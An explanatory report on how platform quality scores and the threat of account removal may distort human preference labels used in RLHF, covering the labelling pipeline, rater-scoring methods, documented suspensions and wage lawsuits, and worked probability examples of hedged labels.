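# How Quality Scores and the Threat of Removal Affect AI Preference Labels

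## What is a preference label, and how is the rater's work checked?

A preference label records which of two AI models' answers to the same prompt a person judged better. This person, the rater, is usually a contractor, and is also called an annotator, tasker or contributor. Companies such as Outlier and Mercor, called platforms, recruit and pay raters on behalf of AI developers. The developers then use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kind of answer raters preferred.

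Platforms also give each rater a quality score, a number or grade based on checks of the rater's work. A rater whose score drops too low can lose the account and sometimes pay already earned. The labels shape the model, so if fear of a low score changes how raters judge, it could change the model too. Cases of raters losing work this way are documented, but how the threat affects their labels is much less certain. Most of what researchers can say about that effect comes from theory and from experiments on related kinds of work.

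### From one comparison to a trained model

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the method. The largest recent public datasets come from the chip maker Nvidia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them in enough detail to follow a single comparison through the process.

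The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and three to five raters independently compared the answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a cover letter for an advertised job. Answer A covers the right experience in stiff prose. Answer B reads far better but mentions a certificate the applicant never claimed to have. The rater may search the web but may not ask a chatbot for help. The rater then picks one of six grades, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", or marks both answers invalid, and writes a sentence or two explaining the choice.

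That scale has no middle option. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie at the centre, and also the eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude, which forces a choice. Raters in *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, could choose "A wins", "B wins" or "tie". Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that the number of steps and the presence of a tie both change the resulting data.

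On many projects the label then goes to a reviewer, a rater who grades other raters' work. Raters for *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the Nvidia series, scored single answers instead of comparing pairs. The data company Scale AI put every annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews.

To merge the raters' separate labels, Wang and colleagues first dropped any comparison that even one rater had marked invalid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three labels that were closest together. They discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. Some averages rounded to zero, meaning a tie, even though no rater had chosen one. They published those ties but left them out of the next step.

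The next step is the reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. The usual formula connecting those numbers to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A is the reward model's number for answer A, and r_B is its number for answer B. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If the two numbers are equal, P is one half. If A's number is one point higher, P is 0.73, and if it is three points higher, P is 0.95. P depends only on the difference between the numbers, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

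During training, the developer knows which answer the rater chose and adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the rater chose A but the model's number for B was two points higher, that probability is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13. If the model's number for A was two points higher, the penalty is only 0.13. Each adjustment raises the chosen answer's number relative to the other's. According to Lambert, almost everyone first reduces the graded label to "chosen" and "rejected", though Wang and colleagues used a variant that gives strong preferences more weight.

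Finally, the developer trains the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, this way, its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts. No human grades the answers during this stage. If the raters missed the invented certificate, the reward model will tend not to penalize similar inventions across a very large number of answers.

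### Why a label is hard to check

If a rater labels a photograph of a bus as a truck, anyone can confirm the mistake. But comparisons of text usually have no clearly correct label, because people want different things from an answer, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. One rater marks the cover letter down for the false certificate. Another prefers it because the applicant will edit the draft, and deleting a false claim is easier than improving the prose. Unless the instructions settle the point, both positions are reasonable. Developers use preferences largely for questions like this, which have no answer key.

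Some disagreement is therefore normal. On 300 prompts in *TaP*, human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% cited for comparison. Even at that rate, two raters disagree on about one pair in five, and this doesn't mean that either was careless.

The developer also cannot check a rater's work by how the model turns out. Training mixes labels from many people and several sources, including AI, so the developer cannot trace a good or bad result to one rater.

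Liu and colleagues add the rater's effort to the Bradley-Terry formula by multiplying the gap between the answers by a number θ, which runs from 0 to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-θ(r_A - r_B)))

In this version, r_A and r_B stand for the true quality of the answers. At θ = 1 the rater is fully committed and the formula is the same as the original. At θ = 0 the rater chooses at random. The platform sees the rater's choices but not θ. A fully committed rater comparing answers one point apart picks the better one 73% of the time, and so does a half-committed rater (θ = 0.5) comparing answers two points apart. To tell these two raters apart, the platform would need to know the quality gap in advance, but it is paying them to find that gap.

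### Four substitutes for a right answer

So platforms test raters against something else. The labelling company HumanSignal tells its contractors in *Quality Standards and Performance Expectations* that it evaluates accuracy, consistency and adherence to guidelines. Scoring these qualities requires a measurable stand-in, and four are common.

A golden question is a task whose answer the platform has already fixed, mixed in with ordinary tasks. In Labelbox's labelling software, according to its *Benchmark* documentation, the first five items in a rater's queue are golden, and each later item has a 10% chance of being golden. The rater gets a score from 0% to 100% for closeness to the fixed answer. Labelbox recommends the method for tasks with "one objectively correct answer", which many comparisons don't have. Golden questions can catch raters who aren't reading when one answer is plainly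 broken, but when the two answers are close, they measure how far the rater agrees with whoever wrote the key. If that person chose the stiff but truthful cover letter, a rater who thought hard and chose the other loses as much as one who picked it at random.

A reviewer who grades a label can read the rater's reasons and may accept an unusual choice if it is well justified. But when the two differ on a matter of taste, the disagreement is recorded as the rater's error. The grade also depends on how well the rater writes, so a rater who judges well but explains it badly, perhaps in a second language, can appear to have judged badly.

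Raters can also be checked by how well they agree with each other, which doesn't require anyone to prepare an answer key. Labelbox's *Quality analysis* documentation calls this consensus scoring. The software compares different people's labels on the same item and picks a winner. Suppose five raters see the two cover letters. Four skim them and choose the better-written one, while the fifth checks the certificate and strongly prefers the other. The filter that Wang and colleagues used would remove the fifth label. That may be a sensible rule for cleaning a dataset, since odd labels are often mistakes, but a platform that used the same comparison to score individual raters would give the most careful of the five a lower score. Filtering can also raise published agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their data, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement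 expected by chance, and they attribute part of it to removing outliers and high-disagreement items. The raters' raw labels may have agreed a good deal less.

Time per task is the easiest of the four to collect. The dashboard described in Labelbox's *Performance dashboard* documentation divides a rater's total labelling time by the number of labels submitted, and also tracks time spent on review and rework. Some platforms also set a target time for each task. A very fast rater may be clicking without reading or may be an expert, and a very slow one may be padding hours or looking things up. Times also depend on the task. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the conversation averages 2,638 characters and each answer 1,695, or roughly a thousand words of reading before any fact-checking, and the spread in conversation length is larger than the average. Two raters who read at the same speed can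 therefore have quite different times because they were assigned conversations of different lengths.

Encord, another labelling company, describes a case of this kind from image work. One annotator took about four times as long per task as her colleagues and seemed to need more training, but her rejection rate for car labels, which she had produced in large numbers, was similar to theirs. This is one vendor's anecdote about image labelling, so it is weak evidence of how often slow raters are good ones. Still, it was observed, whereas the errors described above for golden questions, reviewers and consensus are inferred from how those scores work.

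### Who does the work now

Early public preference datasets relied on crowd-workers or volunteers, with limited quality control. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed most of the work, and the translation company Translated handled the multilingual part. Raters needed a relevant degree for science tasks and experience as a software engineer for coding tasks.

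Platforms have also sought out professional writers. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) profiled reporters who had worked on Outlier, which Scale AI owns. One earned about $35 an hour, and another said most of her projects averaged $17 to $20. She worked mostly in half-hour blocks, rating chatbots' replies in real, anonymised conversations against a list of criteria.

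Lists of that kind, called rubrics, have made up a growing part of the work since 2025. A rubric replaces the question "which is better?" with narrower ones. For the cover letter, these might include whether it addresses each requirement in the advertisement and whether it claims only qualifications the applicant has. In a training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts, and the results of checking an answer against them served directly as the reward, with no second answer to compare. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a single generic list applied to every prompt did worse than lists made for each one, because it missed what the particular prompt required. AI models drafted the lists in that study from reference answers, and lists drafted with those answers were more accurate than lists drafted without them, which helps explain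 why developers still pay people who know a field.

Mercor is the best-known platform for this newer work. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). They use detailed rubrics to grade AI attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Some also write the rubrics, a job that Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing the bar exam. By August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that such jobs attract professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees working a second job at night, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor still seeks generalists to write prompts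 and reference answers and to grade model output, according to a recruiting email that the science writer John Horgan received and quotes in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026).

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of this work is still pairwise comparison. No public figures show how raters' paid hours are split between comparisons and rubrics, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models is also unknown. Comparison remains the standard format for training on preferences, however, and Lambert notes that Arena, a company built on asking people which of two answers they prefer, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026 from selling such tests.

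The missing figure matters when reading accounts of the work, because many recent ones come from people on rubric projects. A rubric makes some checks easier, such as whether a letter invents a certificate, which has a definite answer. Whether the letter's tone suits the employer is still as open to judgment as any comparison, and someone has to decide which criteria to include. A rater's experience of being scored on rubric work is therefore good evidence about how platforms treat raters, but weaker evidence about what happens to a preference label.

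## How do raters lose accounts and pay?

Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the rater who preferred the stiff but truthful cover letter. The platform might reject that one task and withhold the pay for it. It might suspend the account for days or months, or remove the rater from that project but not from others. It might also close the account permanently, sometimes with earned money still in it. Press reports and surveys often use words like "suspended" or "fired" for all four, although the loss may range from a few dollars for a rejected task to a rater's main income for a closed account.

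Interviews, a survey, emails to workers, court filings and the companies' own statements provide direct evidence that all four happen. Most of this evidence is workers' accounts of what happened to them, and hardly any of it shows how they labelled before or afterwards.

### Rejected tasks

Crowdwork platforms, which offer tasks online to a large pool of independent contractors, pay by the task and only if the client approves the work, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Silva wrote for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, and used public sources to identify at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The research maps these suppliers but doesn't compare their contracts clause by clause. Silva does cite a 2024 Intercept Brasil report that one of Google's crowdwork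 platforms required workers to give up the right to collective legal action. This matters to workers whose tasks are rejected, because few people would sue alone over the pay for one task.

Scale AI told SOMO that contributors on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who choose when and how much they work, and that its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. The data company Appen said it had introduced rates that guarantee the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Amazon pointed to its standards for suppliers. In Silva's account of these replies, none of the companies addressed pay for rejected work.

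In *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, a Washington Post investigation, Tan and Cabato (2023) found that the platform Remotasks reserved the right in its terms to withhold payment, remove freelancers from projects or deactivate their accounts for work it deemed inaccurate. A specialist they interviewed objected that such unspecified rules let the company decide whether to pay after the work is done. "Inaccurate" has a fairly clear meaning when a rater labels a photograph of a bus, but when a rater chooses between two cover letters, it may only mean that someone else chose differently.

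The reporters interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks freelancers in the Philippines. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for completed tasks. Supervisors sometimes said the work was inaccurate or late, but other times gave no explanation. A Scale AI spokesperson replied that delays and interruptions were "exceedingly rare" and that the pay system was continually improving. But Tan and Cabato had also seen internal messages in which supervisors often announced late or missing payments, several times in one month on some projects. On those projects at least, delays do not seem to have been rare.

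The workers' reports still don't show how common these problems were. Former employees put the platform's Philippine workforce at 10,000 or more, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Much of the work was labelling images and video and editing text, rather than comparing answers. The investigation documents what one large company did in the years before preference work became a big part of its business.

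In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a more recent study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a person who had worked on several platforms said that rejections typically came without a reason, which left no way to improve. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down one of their answers. Outlier did have an appeal process, the worker said, but managers often discouraged appeals because of the labour involved and advised people to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead.

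The advice is reasonable if only the average matters. If a rater with 20 grades averaging 4.5 out of 5 receives an unfair 2, the average falls to 4.38, and five perfect grades in a row bring it back to 4.5. But without an appeal, nobody re-examines the answer, so any mistake by the reviewer stays in the rater's record and possibly in the data.

Software can also withhold pay without any reviewer. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a US teacher with a PhD who spent two hours reworking a document on Outlier. The system flagged two issues to correct before the task's timer ran out. The teacher fixed one but couldn't identify the other, and faced getting nothing for the task. For the article, two reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 in depth, nearly all of whom trained language models.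 Two of the workers confirmed that they received no pay for tasks still unfinished after the allotted overtime, though not every project had this rule. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

### Suspensions

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on the major social media platforms and through worker networks. Respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

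Of these workers, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of that group were not paid during the suspension. If all 160 people answered the question, about 50 had been suspended, about 44 of them without pay. Only 14% said their employer stated the metrics for staying in good standing completely clearly, while 50% chose "somewhat unclear" and 36% "very unclear". Those three answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say "mostly clear". Some of the 50% may therefore have understood the rules fairly well, but the missing option is less likely to explain the 36%.

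In interviews, a GlobalLogic worker in Texas described almost no training and an expected accuracy of 97%, based on written guidance that didn't cover the range of AI answers the raters had to judge. A Telus worker said the company graded raters every week using quality-control tasks. Neither worker explained how their company decided what counted as accurate. The 97% standard is far above the agreement of nearly 80% among the human raters in *TaP*. If a platform measured accuracy on open comparisons by agreement with another person, almost any honest rater would fail that standard, so it is only realistic if most of the test items have a clear answer.

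The survey is seriously limited because people chose to take part. Workers with a complaint or a link to the union were probably more likely to see it and answer. People who lost an account and left the field were less likely to see it, which may bias the results somewhat in the other direction. A random sample of 160 would give the 31% figure a margin of error of about seven points either way, but no such margin can be calculated for volunteers. The report also describes the 31% as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two must be a mistake.

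The respondents also did different jobs, including rating search results, moderating content, writing, and evaluating chatbots. About four in five were employees of a vendor. Only 19%, or roughly 30 people, were independent contractors, the usual status on Outlier. The suspension figure covers all of these workers and includes anyone ever suspended, for any reason. It is good evidence that unpaid suspension is familiar to American data workers, but it can't show what share of people who compare chatbot answers are suspended without pay, or how often a low quality score is the cause.

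In one interview, a former Outlier worker described logging in one February to find the account suspended for violating community guidelines. The worker wrote to support and received what looked like an automated template that said nothing about the case. There was no formal way to appeal. Assuming the job was over, the worker sent a farewell message to a favourite manager. Three months later, after no work or pay from Outlier in the meantime, the worker heard back from the manager, who got the suspension lifted. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account without good cause and that it had taken a person to dispute the flag. This is plausible, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity report no explanation from Outlier that would confirm it.

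Hundreds of workers lost access to Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2024 for reasons that seem to have had nothing to do with their work. Mechanical Turk is an older marketplace for small online tasks, including surveys and AI training. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*, the first notices went out on 16 May, and a large wave followed near the end of August. The notices said that workers' Amazon Payments accounts had been suspended and that they couldn't use Mechanical Turk until those accounts were in good standing. Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for the marketplace's workers, posted a form to count the cases and had received 305 reports by the end of the first week of September. When the article was published, Turkopticon could confirm 146 reinstatements.

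The affected workers met several times to look for something they had in common, such as a task or a bank, and found nothing. They suspected a fault in the payments system. Amazon's customer service departments passed some of them back and forth and told others to open a new account. Workers said that opening a new account seriously breached Amazon's terms, and Amazon later banned two people who had followed the advice. A new account also lacks the qualifications a worker has earned over the years.

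Amazon replied that the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers and was fully resolved. It disputed Turkopticon's reinstatement figures and the timeline, but declined to clarify the timeline when Computer Weekly asked. Amazon may well be right about the proportion. Silva notes that it advertises a Mechanical Turk workforce of more than 500,000, and 305 people would be about 0.06% of that. The effect on individuals was still severe, and one 68-year-old man could not buy food or pay his rent.

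Workers with good records were suspended too. Krista Pawloski, an organiser at Turkopticon, was suspended in January 2024, in an earlier round of mass suspensions. She had completed almost a million tasks since 2008, with around 140 rejections. She now does hardly any work on the platform. In her interview with AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Pawloski said the platform justifies its silence about suspensions as a defence against scammers. That is partly reasonable, because a fraudster who learns which check caught them can avoid it next time, but it also leaves honest workers without an explanation.

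### Removal from a project

Raters often lose a project because the client has changed its plans. Uber, which now sells AI training work as well as taxi rides, recruited contractors for a Google programme called Project Sandbox and ended contracts one month into an expected three, according to Business Insider's *Uber headhunted PhDs to join 'Project Sandbox'*. About a dozen people worked on the project, though it wasn't clear how many lost their contracts. The Verge's *Uber laid off contractors developing AI tools for Google* quotes Uber's email to the workers, which attributed the decision to a change in the client's "internal priorities" rather than to their performance.

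Bitter (2026), in *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, another report for Business Insider, interviewed two current Uber AI trainers and two whom the company had recently let go. All four said the job paid better than similar ones they had held. Uber ended the contract of one, who had previously trained AI for Google through another company, about a week after the work began, in an email with no explanation. A current worker said that at least one teammate had also gone, which he learned from colleagues outside work channels. Uber and Google did not respond to Business Insider.

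The same report describes how raters can lose work without being formally removed. Uber told two of the workers to expect 20 to 40 hours a week, with the number set by management. Some contractors got nearly full-time hours, while others got none and were told to check again the following week. One man, recruited at $150 an hour, never received any hours and eventually learned that his project had ended. Outlier workers call a lack of tasks the "Empty Queue", and AlgorithmWatch's interviews describe long periods without tasks and people staying up all night to catch new ones. An Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about being stuck on a project that had no work and that the company would not let people leave. Without a formal removal, these raters have no decision to appeal, and they may not be able to tell whether the platform ran out of tasks or stopped sending them any.

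A client can also drop a whole platform. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue at the time. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. At least 100 of Appen's direct employees lost their jobs, but Silva could not establish how many independent contributors lost work. That number probably matters most here, and companies have less reason to announce it because contributors who stop getting tasks don't count as laid off.

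### Closed accounts with money inside

The clearest case involving preference labels is that of an Outlier worker in India who compared two AI models' answers to the same prompt, for about five hours a day over roughly three days. The first $5 or so had not arrived after a week, but the worker kept going and earned about $20 to $30. Outlier then emailed the worker about a policy breach and suspended the account. The worker asked for an explanation, got no proper response, and told AlgorithmWatch, "I was paid nothing at all." Outlier's reply to the reporters did not address specific allegations, so there is no public account of which policy it meant.

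Outlier called this a suspension, but for the worker it amounted to a closed account because neither the work nor the money came back. A suspension and a closure can look identical at first, and the worker may wait months to find out which it is. The former Outlier worker whose manager stepped in after three months had also assumed the job was gone.

Mechanical Turk workers also could not receive payments from the marketplace while their accounts were suspended. A worker interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity described a man who lost access to close to $1,000 in his account on an unnamed platform and got the account back two years later. This story is second-hand, so its details deserve less weight than what the Indian worker reported first-hand. The same interviewee said suspension was one of workers' biggest fears because they could lose access to their money.

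Asking about missing pay could be risky. Remotasks freelancers told Tan and Cabato that their attempts to trace lost payments often failed, and that the platform deactivated some freelancers' accounts after they tried. Scale AI's published reply addressed how often payments were late but did not mention these deactivations. If asking did lead to deactivation, a rater owed a small sum had good reason to drop the matter rather than risk the account.

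### The wage lawsuits against Scale AI

Several former workers have taken Scale AI to court over pay. The best-known case is a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, which Steve McKinney filed in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that the company wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors and underpaid them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). According to the complaint, as summarised in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the company recruited people for Outlier with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or deny pay when work ran past a time limit. McKinney also alleged that Scale AI moved workers to lower-paying projects without notice.

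California guarantees a minimum wage, overtime and breaks to employees but not to independent contractors. Its law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A platform that times and scores every task makes the first harder to prove, because close monitoring is evidence that it controls how its raters work.

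In January 2025, Amber Rogowicz also sued Scale AI, alleging that her pay worked out at $15 an hour, below California's minimum of $16 at the time, according to *Scale AI hit by its second employee wage lawsuit*. Another group sued that month over distressing material. In May, Chloe Agape, a former employee in New York who had begun as a contractor, alleged that the company didn't pay for meetings, phone calls or work beyond the time allotted for a task. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI on the day Agape filed. Scale AI said that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive", that its teams worked to ensure fair pay, and that it would defend itself vigorously.

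Scale AI has since agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the McKinney case, while denying liability. The court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an undated article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The article does not report final approval. The settlement covers people who worked as contributors for Scale AI, for Smart Ecosystem or through the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Agape appears to fall outside it if she lived in New York throughout that period, and the status of her suit is unclear.

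The parties settled before trial, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true. The case was about employment status and unpaid time, so a ruling would not have settled whether Scale AI removed raters fairly. A separate federal suit from October 2024 is more relevant to that question. According to AlgorithmWatch, it accuses Scale AI, Outlier and HireArt of terminating more than 500 workers without the 60 days' notice the law requires. However, that complaint is about the lack of notice rather than the workers' scores.

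### How many removals follow a low score?

Some raters lose pay or access because their work is judged to be poor. Remotasks supervisors told freelancers that the company was withholding money for inaccurate work. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, vendors often have automated systems that flag workers who miss certain metrics, and may suspend them until they take a new test. Such a rule is close to the removal threshold that raters fear.

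But no platform gave a low score as the reason for any of the individual suspensions and terminations described above. Outlier cited community guidelines in one case and a breach of policy in another, Amazon cited payment accounts, and Uber cited the client's priorities or gave no reason. Some of the vaguer notices may have been prompted by a low score, suspected fraud or doubt about who was using the account. Platforms have grounds for such suspicions. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found sellers offering verified Outlier accounts to people who were not their owners. Workers have also alleged another motive. GlobalLogic dismissed people who were improving Gemini after they raised concerns about pay and conditions, according to press reports from September 2025 that Silva cites.

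A rater might avoid a low score by choosing safer answers, but can't avoid a payments fault or a cancelled project that way. If most removals have nothing to do with scores, the actual penalty for an unusual label could be small. Raters could still fear it greatly, because a rater who gets a notice without a reason may blame their last difficult judgement.

No platform appears to publish how many raters it removes or why, how much earned pay it withholds, or how often appeals succeed. Without those figures, researchers and raters can't calculate the chance that a disputed label will lead to a rater losing their account. Raters have to estimate it from their own experience and other workers' stories, such as that of the man whose $1,000 disappeared for two years.

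## What does a removal threshold reward?

A removal threshold is the score below which a platform suspends a rater, takes them off a project or closes their account. To stay above it, the rater must give answers that match a key, satisfy a reviewer or agree with other raters. Usually the rater also believes those answers are right. When they don't, they can protect their account by giving an answer they disagree with.

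Suppose a rater prefers the stiff but truthful cover letter and expects the reviewer to skim both letters and choose the better-written one. An honest label may lower the rater's score, while choosing the better-written letter is safe.

Developers don't always put raters in this position. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI filtered raters by agreement. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not; they chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Their raters therefore had little reason to guess what anyone else would prefer.

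The argument that removal thresholds distort labels is based mostly on arithmetic and economic theory. The closest workplace evidence is about stock analysts and freelancers, not people who compare AI answers.

### How often a careful rater fails

Take an invented platform that tests raters on 20 golden questions at a time and requires at least 16 matches with the key, or 80%. A careful rater matches the key 85% of the time, which is above the bar. If every question is equally hard and independent of the others, the chance of exactly k matches is

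P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 20. Adding up the chances for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches gives 0.83, so the rater fails 17% of the time. The chance of passing ten reviews in a row is 0.83 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.15. This careful rater therefore has about an 85% chance of failing at least once. If reviews came every week, as a Telus worker described to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, that would take ten weeks.

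The rater is at risk because each review has only 20 questions. On average the rater gets 17 right, and 15 is a fail, so two more misses than usual are enough. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.6 questions either way. With 100 questions and the same 80% bar, the rater averages 85 and fails at 79. Failing then takes six more misses than usual, but chance typically moves the score by only about 3.6, so the probability of failing a review drops to about 7%. If the platform divided 200 golden questions into two reviews of 100, the rater would fail at least one 13% of the time, compared with 85% for ten reviews of 20.

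Longer reviews don't remove the problem if they are repeated. Over ten reviews of 100 questions each, the same rater still has about an even chance of failing at least one. Short reviews also let weak raters pass. A rater who matches the key only 75% of the time, and so should fail, passes a 20-question review 41% of the time and a 100-question review about 15% of the time.

Real questions vary in difficulty, which changes the numbers somewhat. Suppose 14 of the 20 have obvious answers that the rater always gets right, and the other six are matters of taste on which the rater matches the key half the time. The rater still averages 85%, but the chance of failing falls to 11% for one review and 69% over ten, and all the failures come from the six questions of taste.

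A target close to 100% is harsher. A GlobalLogic worker described a 97% target to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. On a 20-question review, only a perfect score would meet that target, because one miss gives 95%. A rater whose true rate was exactly 97% would fail such a review 46% of the time.

With the 80% bar and equally hard questions, one more match in every 20 would raise the careful rater's score from 85% to 90%. That cuts the chance of failing one review from 17% to 4%, and of failing at least one in ten from 85% to 36%. The rater could find the extra match by reading more closely, or by spotting a question on which the key's author probably disagrees with them and giving the author's answer. Both methods improve the score equally. Since golden questions look like ordinary tasks, a rater who uses the second method has to use it on ordinary tasks too, and those labels go into the training data.

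### When a tie is the safe answer

The safest label for a rater who fears removal depends on how the platform treats near misses. In another invented case, the scale has three steps: A is better, tie, and B is better. The rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the reviewer will choose A, a 40% chance of B, and no chance of a tie. The rater's own opinion of the answers doesn't affect which label is safest.

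If the platform accepts only an exact match, recording A passes 60% of the time and recording a tie never passes. If it also accepts labels one step away, a tie always passes, because it is one step from both A and B. Recording A still passes only 60% of the time, since B is two steps away. Some platforms might instead give part of a point for a near miss. The average scores under four possible rules are:

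| Scoring rule | Rater records A | Rater records a tie | Rater records B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Full credit one step away | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Half credit one step away | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Three-quarters credit one step away | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

In this example, a tie scores better on average whenever the credit for a near miss is larger than the probability of the reviewer's most likely choice. If the rater were 90% sure the reviewer would say A, then A would be the better choice, even with three-quarters credit for a near miss.

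Fear of removal can therefore distort labels in opposite ways, depending on the scoring rule. Under the exact-match rule, a rater who finds the answers equal still records A, which adds a clear preference to the dataset that the rater doesn't hold. If near misses earn full credit, a rater who prefers A may record a tie, and a real preference is lost. Such a tie is a hedged label, which is a tie or weak preference chosen because it is easy to defend.

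A threshold complicates the half-credit rule because the rater needs to pass, not necessarily to get the highest average. Suppose one question is left in the review. If the rater needs half a point to pass, marking a tie guarantees a pass, while choosing A gives only a 60% chance. If the rater needs a full point, a tie guarantees failure, so A is the better choice. Two raters with identical opinions could therefore record different labels because one had made an extra mistake earlier in the week.

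Statisticians have worked out the general version of this problem for forecasts. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that when a score counts any forecast within a fixed distance of the outcome as correct, the best forecast is the midpoint of the range, twice that distance wide, that is most likely to contain the outcome. For scales of whole numbers, *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) finds that exact-match scoring favours the single most likely value, while scoring with a tolerance favours the most likely group of neighbouring values. It also extends earlier proofs that exact-match scoring is essentially the only rule under which naming the most likely value is always best. A platform that counts near misses as correct to be more lenient to raters therefore also changes which label is best for them to give.

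Removing the tie from the scale doesn't prevent hedging. Take the six-grade scale that Wang and colleagues used, and suppose a rater expects the reviewer to choose as follows:

| Reviewer's grade | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| A much better | 10% |
| A better | 30% |
| A slightly better | 20% |
| B slightly better | 15% |
| B better | 20% |
| B much better | 5% |

Under exact matching, the rater's best choice is "A better". If the platform accepts one step either way, "A better" passes 60% of the time, but "A slightly better" passes 65% of the time because it also matches some of the reviewer's possible votes for B. The difference is small here, but it would still push raters to report strong preferences as weak ones, which would affect training if the developer gives more weight to strong preferences.

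Gneiting also ran a simulation that shows how badly a score can rank people when it doesn't fit the task. Three forecasters predicted a volatile daily asset price 100,000 times. The statistician knew how the computer generated the prices and always gave the true average for that day. The pessimist predicted 0.05 every day. The statistician did best when Gneiting scored them by squared error, but the pessimist did best by a wide margin under percentage error, a measure businesses often use. Similarly, a rater who always picks the longer or more polished answer could do well on a quality score if the reviewers happened to share that taste.

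### What losing the account costs

The pay for one comparison is small, but a rater who fails a review can lose all the work that would have followed. The data workers who answered the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours, or about $435 a week. At that wage, a comparison that takes half an hour pays $7.50. If a removed rater needed eight weeks to find equivalent work (an invented figure), removal would cost $3,480 in lost wages. A label that raised the chance of removal by 0.22 percentage points, or about one in 460, would then carry an expected loss as large as the payment for the task.

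The rater gets the same $7.50 for a safe label as for an honest one. A rater who cared only about money would avoid any added risk of removal, unless avoiding it took extra time.

Precarity, meaning dependence on work that can end at any moment without notice, reason or appeal, raises the expected cost of removal. If the rater could appeal, and half of appeals succeeded immediately, that cost would fall to $1,740. A rater with a good reason for an unusual label would probably expect better odds than that. Without an appeal, the rater can't use that reason to recover the account after the platform closes it.

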